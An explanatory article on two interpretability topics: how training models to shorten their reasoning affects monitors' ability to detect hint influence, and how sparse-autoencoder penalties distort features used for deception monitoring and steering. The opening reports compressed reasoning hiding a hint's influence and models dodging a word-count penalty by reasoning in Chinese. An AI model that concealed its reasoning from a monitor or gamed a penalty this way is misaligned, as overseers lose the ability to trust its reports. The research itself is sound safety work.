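Other models predicted the trained model's answers to related questions, with and without its reasoning on the original question, to measure how informative that reasoning was. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the reasoning provides. If predictions are right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

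This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but it did not follow length closely.

| Model and method | Reduction in reasoning length | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, group penalty | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, group penalty | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

The main cause was that the trained models had become less consistent. They more often gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and no explanation could have helped a reader predict that variation. On a diabetes task, the original Olmo3-7B based its answers almost entirely on the patient's glucose level. After L1 training, glucose still appeared as the main factor in the model's reasoning, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and the score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Across all settings, the change in score correlated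 more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning alone that something had swayed the model's answer. When the influence was a user's known opinions, shortening the reasoning had little effect. No trained model's score fell by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The monitor could detect the influence from a brief mention of the user's views, which takes few tokens. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a similar result from MacDermott and colleagues (2025), who found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitoring. Models learned to get around that penalty by reasoning in Chinese, perhaps because Chinese text has no spaces between words.

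Misleading hints in medical questions, such as a sentence stating that most colleagues favor a particular wrong answer, were harder to detect after training had greatly shortened the models' reasoning. Detection scores fell by 0.1 or less for most of the trained models, but all three models trained with L1's smallest budget, 512 tokens, lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The drop depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on its final length. Olmo3-7B wrote more on the smallest budget than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

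The compressed reasoning hid the hint's influence in two ways. Among responses that gave the suggested answer, the share in which Qwen3-8B appeared to ignore the hint rose from 6% to 40%. The share in which Qwen3-4B mentioned the hint but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion already reached on medical grounds rose from 11% to 37%. Such a response shows a monitor the hint but gives no sign that the hint changed the answer.

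## What does a sparsity penalty do to the features it is meant to find?

An L1 penalty makes a sparse autoencoder underestimate how strongly each feature is present and drop weak features. Newer designs avoid most of these errors by controlling the number of active features, L0, more directly. But a low L0 doesn't guarantee that each feature stands for one concept, because an autoencoder can often lower the count by merging several concepts into one feature.

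The training described here changes only the autoencoder, not the language model under study. The distortions therefore affect what researchers conclude about the model, but they affect its behavior only if someone uses the features to steer it.

### Why researchers want few active features

At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, its activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because models store more concepts than their activations have dimensions. Each concept gets its own direction, and the directions overlap slightly, which causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

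A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo this packing. Its encoder computes a strength for each of thousands of features and sets negative values to zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results to rebuild the activations. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the word "Canada", which might activate features for countries, North America and words that start with C. With so few active features, a person can read what the model represents, and a monitor might watch for concepts such as deception.

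Gradient descent can't minimize L0 directly, for the same reason it can't minimize the 0–1 loss, and finding the best small set of features is NP-hard in general. Training therefore often penalizes L1 instead, which is the sum of the features' strengths.

### How L1 shrinks what it keeps

Take a single feature whose direction has length 1. Its true strength is x and the autoencoder reports a. Training minimizes

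½(x − a)² + λ·a, with a ≥ 0.

The slope with respect to a is a − x + λ, which is zero at a = x − λ. If x is less than λ, the slope is positive for every allowed a, so the best value is 0. The reported strength is therefore

a = max(0, x − λ).

An L0 penalty would instead add the same λ to the loss for any active feature, regardless of its strength. The feature would stay active only if dropping it increased the error by more than λ, and it would then keep its full strength. The table uses λ = 0.5.

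| True strength | Reported under L1 | Reported under L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

The L1 penalty understates every strong feature and keeps a weak one that L0 would drop. It also inflates the ratio of the strongest feature to the next strongest from 2.5 to 3.6.

Statisticians know this effect, called shrinkage, from the lasso, a regression method that Tibshirani introduced in 1996. The lasso penalizes the absolute values of a regression's coefficients, which sets some to zero and shrinks the rest. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same result for sparse autoencoders and measured it in Pythia-70m, a small language model. In every layer but the last, the rebuilt activations averaged less than 90% of the length of the originals.

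The derivation assumed a direction of length 1, and training has to enforce this. Otherwise, doubling a direction's length and halving the feature's strength would give the same reconstruction at half the L1 penalty. Repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero without making any feature inactive. Developers therefore fix the length of every direction, or multiply each strength by the length of its direction before computing the penalty.

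### How much of the error is shrinkage?

A refit test can measure shrinkage. It holds the active features and their directions fixed and adjusts only the strengths to minimize reconstruction error. If a penalty has lowered the strengths, refitting should raise them.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) reports this test on a small artificial model that had only eight dimensions for 32 concepts. The model represented 22 of them and dropped the other ten, so Bal knew which concepts an autoencoder should find. Bal compared an autoencoder that had an L1 penalty with a TopK autoencoder, which has no penalty and keeps only the k largest feature strengths for each input. Both had about four active features per input. A concept counted as recovered if the direction of at least one feature nearly matched the concept's direction.

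| | L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts recovered | 77% | 100% |
| Fall in reconstruction error after refitting | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| Average change in strength after refitting | +22.5% | −0.05% |

The rise of nearly a quarter in average strength is strong evidence of shrinkage, since the same test left the average TopK strength unchanged. The 91% fall in error is weaker evidence, because refitting also removed almost two-thirds of the TopK autoencoder's error, although no penalty had biased its strengths. Even without a penalty, encoders set some strengths too high and others too low, and refitting corrects those errors too.

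TopK had lower reconstruction error at every level of sparsity Bal tested, but its advantage in recovering concepts disappeared when more features were active. With nine active features it recovered 23% of the concepts, while L1 autoencoders recovered 27% with about eight and 23% with about eleven. Each of the 22 concepts was present in only 5% of inputs, so an average input contained about one, and nine active features were far too many.

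Shrinkage accounts for less of the error in real language models. When Wright and Sharkey gave each feature an adjustable scaling factor and trained only those factors, without a penalty, the squared error in Pythia-70m fell by just 6%. Retraining the feature directions as well brought the reduction to 9%. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues ran the refit test on autoencoders trained on language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). As in Bal's test, refitting raised the average strength under L1 but not under TopK. It closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two, so the L1 penalty must do some of its harm by changing which features the autoencoder learns.

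### Three replacements for the L1 penalty

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) keeps the L1 penalty but limits the distortion it can cause. In a gated autoencoder, a gate determines whether each feature is active, and a separate calculation estimates the feature's strength. The penalty applies only to the gate. If it lowers a gate's value from 3 to 2.5, the gate stays open and the feature's estimated strength can still be 3.

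Because the gate's on-or-off output has no useful gradient, training also requires the gate values to reconstruct the activations through a frozen copy of the decoder. Each training step therefore takes about 50% more compute.

Gated autoencoders showed no shrinkage and typically needed half as many active features as ordinary L1 autoencoders for a similar reconstruction. To find the source of the improvement, researchers froze the feature directions of an L1 autoencoder and retrained only the calculation of feature strengths. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement, so most of it came from better directions. In a blind comparison, human raters found features from the two designs about equally interpretable.

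TopK autoencoders need no L1 penalty, and the developer sets L0 by choosing k. However, every token then gets the same number of features. With k = 2, a token whose true feature strengths are 3, 2.9 and 2.8 loses an important feature, while one with strengths of 3, 0.1 and 0.05 keeps a trivial one. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead, so complicated tokens can use more features than simple ones.

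When features compete for a limited number of places, some can also go permanently unused, because a feature that is never selected gets no training signal. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features can go unused without countermeasures. They initialized each encoder as the transpose of its decoder and also trained unused features to reconstruct the remaining error. With these changes, only 7% of features went unused in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million. The problem also occurs in designs other than TopK. They cite an earlier autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million features were in use.

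A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each feature its own threshold. Strengths below the threshold become zero and those above it stay unchanged, as in the L0 column of the first table. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train this design on L0 itself instead of the L1 surrogate. The step at the threshold has no useful slope, so they use a straight-through estimator, which computes the output with the true step but uses an artificial slope for the gradient, making the gradient approximate. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than gated and TopK autoencoders at the same sparsity.

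### The limits of a one-step encoder

Even without a penalty, an encoder may select the wrong features. It calculates all the feature strengths in one step, whereas a slower method could search for the best combination for each input. The difference between the two results is called the amortization gap.

Suppose three concepts have the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.71, 0.71). The encoder for feature C computes a weighted sum of the two coordinates and subtracts a threshold. If feature C must stay inactive when A or B appears alone, however strongly, neither weight can be positive. But then the weighted sum for C can't be positive either, so feature C never becomes active. A search avoids this problem because it can compare the possible explanations of each input.

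In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove more generally that a one-layer encoder can't always find the correct features when there are more concepts than dimensions and two or more can be present at once. This holds even under conditions where a search could find them.

They also trained two autoencoders on GPT-2 Small with the same L1 penalty but different encoders. Adding a hidden layer to the encoder reduced the reconstruction error from 0.061 to 0.055 and the number of active features from 36 to 31. GPT-4o then wrote explanations of 500 features from each autoencoder and used them to try to predict when the features would be active. The median score was about 0.6 without the hidden layer and 0.83 with it, where 1 is perfect.

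This is good evidence that the encoder limits what an autoencoder finds, although the share of unused features also rose, from 11% to 22%. A slower method that searched for each input's code scored no better than the ordinary autoencoder. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they had not tuned it well enough.

### One feature absorbs another

Even with a perfect encoder and an exact L0 penalty, an autoencoder's features could still fail to match concepts one to one, because L0 is itself a surrogate for what researchers want. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption* how this happens when one concept always implies another.

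The word "short" starts with S. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the rest of the meaning of "short" has (0, 1), each with strength 1. An autoencoder can learn the two directions separately, or it can give the "short" feature the combined direction (0.71, 0.71) and leave the "starts with S" feature inactive whenever "short" appears.

| Features learned | Active on "sun" | Active on "short" | L0 on "short" | L1 on "short" |
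|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | "starts with S" (1) | "starts with S" (1), "short" (1) | 2 | 2 |
| Absorbed | "starts with S" (1) | "short" (1.41) | 1 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct these directions perfectly, so the one with the lower penalty has the lower loss. Absorption lowers the L1 penalty by 29% and the L0 penalty by 50%. Under TopK, it frees a place that another feature can use. Replacing L1 with L0 therefore removes shrinkage but not absorption. The proof by Chanin and colleagues that absorption lowers L1 ignores the lengths of the directions, but its conclusion also holds in this example, where every direction has length 1.

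This exact case occurred in an autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B. One feature responded to most words starting with S but not to "short", which activated a separate feature for that word. Turning off the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but this effect was no longer significant when the "starts with S" component had been removed from the feature's direction beforehand. The "short" feature therefore carried information that seemed to belong to the more general feature.

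Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested. The set included hundreds of publicly available autoencoders and covered L1, TopK and JumpReLU designs. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes its place.

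A strong L0 penalty can also have the opposite effect and replace specific features with a general one. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when this becomes worthwhile. If k specific concepts are present and each differs from their shared direction by an amount α, the general feature alone is cheaper when λ exceeds

α²·k/(k − 1).

Suppose "apple", "banana" and "pear" are all present and α is 0.5. Three specific features give a loss of 3λ, while a single "fruit" feature gives a loss of λ plus a reconstruction error of 0.75. The single feature has the lower loss when λ is above 0.375, even though it can't distinguish the fruits.

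*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) disputes the idea that absorption involves a specific concept contained entirely within a general one. In 99.99% of the absorption cases it examined, each of the two features covered some tokens that the other did not. The incentive to absorb doesn't require a strict hierarchy, though. In an artificial test by Chanin and colleagues, a weaker form of absorption appeared even when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time. A feature can also fail to activate for reasons other than absorption. In the 2026 study's set of Indonesian verbs, most misses occurred because the language model itself represented the first letter weakly.

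### An L0 that is too low

Training can also push an autoencoder to merge concepts that merely tend to occur together. Suppose concepts A and B each appear alone in 10% of inputs and together in another 20%, always with strength 1, and the autoencoder can use only one feature per input. With the correct directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), it misses one concept whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.20. Tilting the directions to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) reduces the error to 0.08. Training to minimize reconstruction error therefore favors two mixtures over the two actual concepts.

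Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated this on artificial data with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. They limited an autoencoder to five active features. After training, its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder with the correct directions and the same limit. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct directions are not a local minimum, so gradient descent that starts anywhere near them moves away.

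When concepts tend to exclude each other, the features mix in negative amounts instead. A feature for French poetry might contain a little of the opposite of "Harry Potter". An L0 that is too high also produces mixtures, but in the artificial tests it left many features correct, whereas an L0 that was too low affected all of them. Starting training with a high L0 and lowering it worked, but starting low and raising it later did not fully repair the damage. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds that mixing is worse in narrower autoencoders, which have fewer features.

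These results cast doubt on a standard way of comparing designs, by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. The advantages reported for gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders come largely from such comparisons. If the chosen L0 is too low, an autoencoder with exactly the right features would fail this test.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend checking how much the features' directions overlap, since mixing makes them more alike. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of features also identified known concepts best near that value. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. The evidence that a very low L0 is harmful is clearer than the evidence that 200 is right. In the earlier study by Chanin and colleagues, the features that best identified first letters came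 from autoencoders with an L0 between about 25 and 100.

### Ranking, thresholding and steering by strength

Shrinkage can change the order of features because it doesn't reduce them all by the same amount. When Wright and Sharkey retrained the decoder without a penalty, features that were often active tended to need larger upward corrections than rare ones. A common feature can therefore rank below an equally strong rare one.

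A monitor that raises an alarm when a feature passes a threshold can compensate for shrinkage with a lower threshold, but absorption is harder to correct. In an artificial test by Chanin and colleagues, the strength of the general concept varied slightly.

| True strength of general concept | Specific concept present? | Reported strength of general feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | no | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | yes | 0.22 |
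| 0.90 | yes | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | yes | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 would miss the general concept whenever the specific one was present, and no positive threshold would catch the last case. If the concept were deception, the monitor could work on most examples but fail on one kind. When researchers can label a concept in advance, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labeled activations) may be safer. In the first-letter task, no autoencoder feature matched the probes' average accuracy.

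Steering adds a feature's direction to the model's activations to make the model express a concept more strongly. With the tilted direction (0.8, 0.6), steering toward concept A also steers toward concept B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such mixtures help explain why steering with sparse autoencoders often disappoints, but did not test this. Removing a feature has a similar problem. Turning off the "starts with S" feature has no effect on the word "short", and turning off the "short" feature also removes information about the word's first letter.

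Bal's audit tested detection and steering separately, using two TopK autoencoders. In the one with four active features, all 22 concepts had a feature with a closely matching direction, but for two of them that feature never became active when the concept appeared alone. In the one with 13 active features, the same was true of three of the 18 recovered concepts. The abstract's figure of up to 77% comes from an earlier run of the second autoencoder and counts the closest feature to each of the 22 concepts, however poor the match. Of the 17 features that never became active in that run, only one matched its concept closely enough to count as recovered.

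This happened because the artificial model had stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions along the same line, and the autoencoders learned one feature per line. Because a feature's strength can't be negative, each of these features responded to only one concept in its pair. But when Bal forced the feature to a negative value, the other concept appeared in the output, and it changed 143 to 310 times as much as the remaining concepts did on average. The feature was useless for detecting that concept but very good for steering toward it, so Bal recommends testing a feature separately for each use.

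A sparsity penalty can't have caused this failure, since neither autoencoder had one. Bal also examined a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, where only seven of 83 concepts had a reasonably close feature. One of these features never became active when its concept was present, but seven features are weak evidence of how common the problem is in real models.
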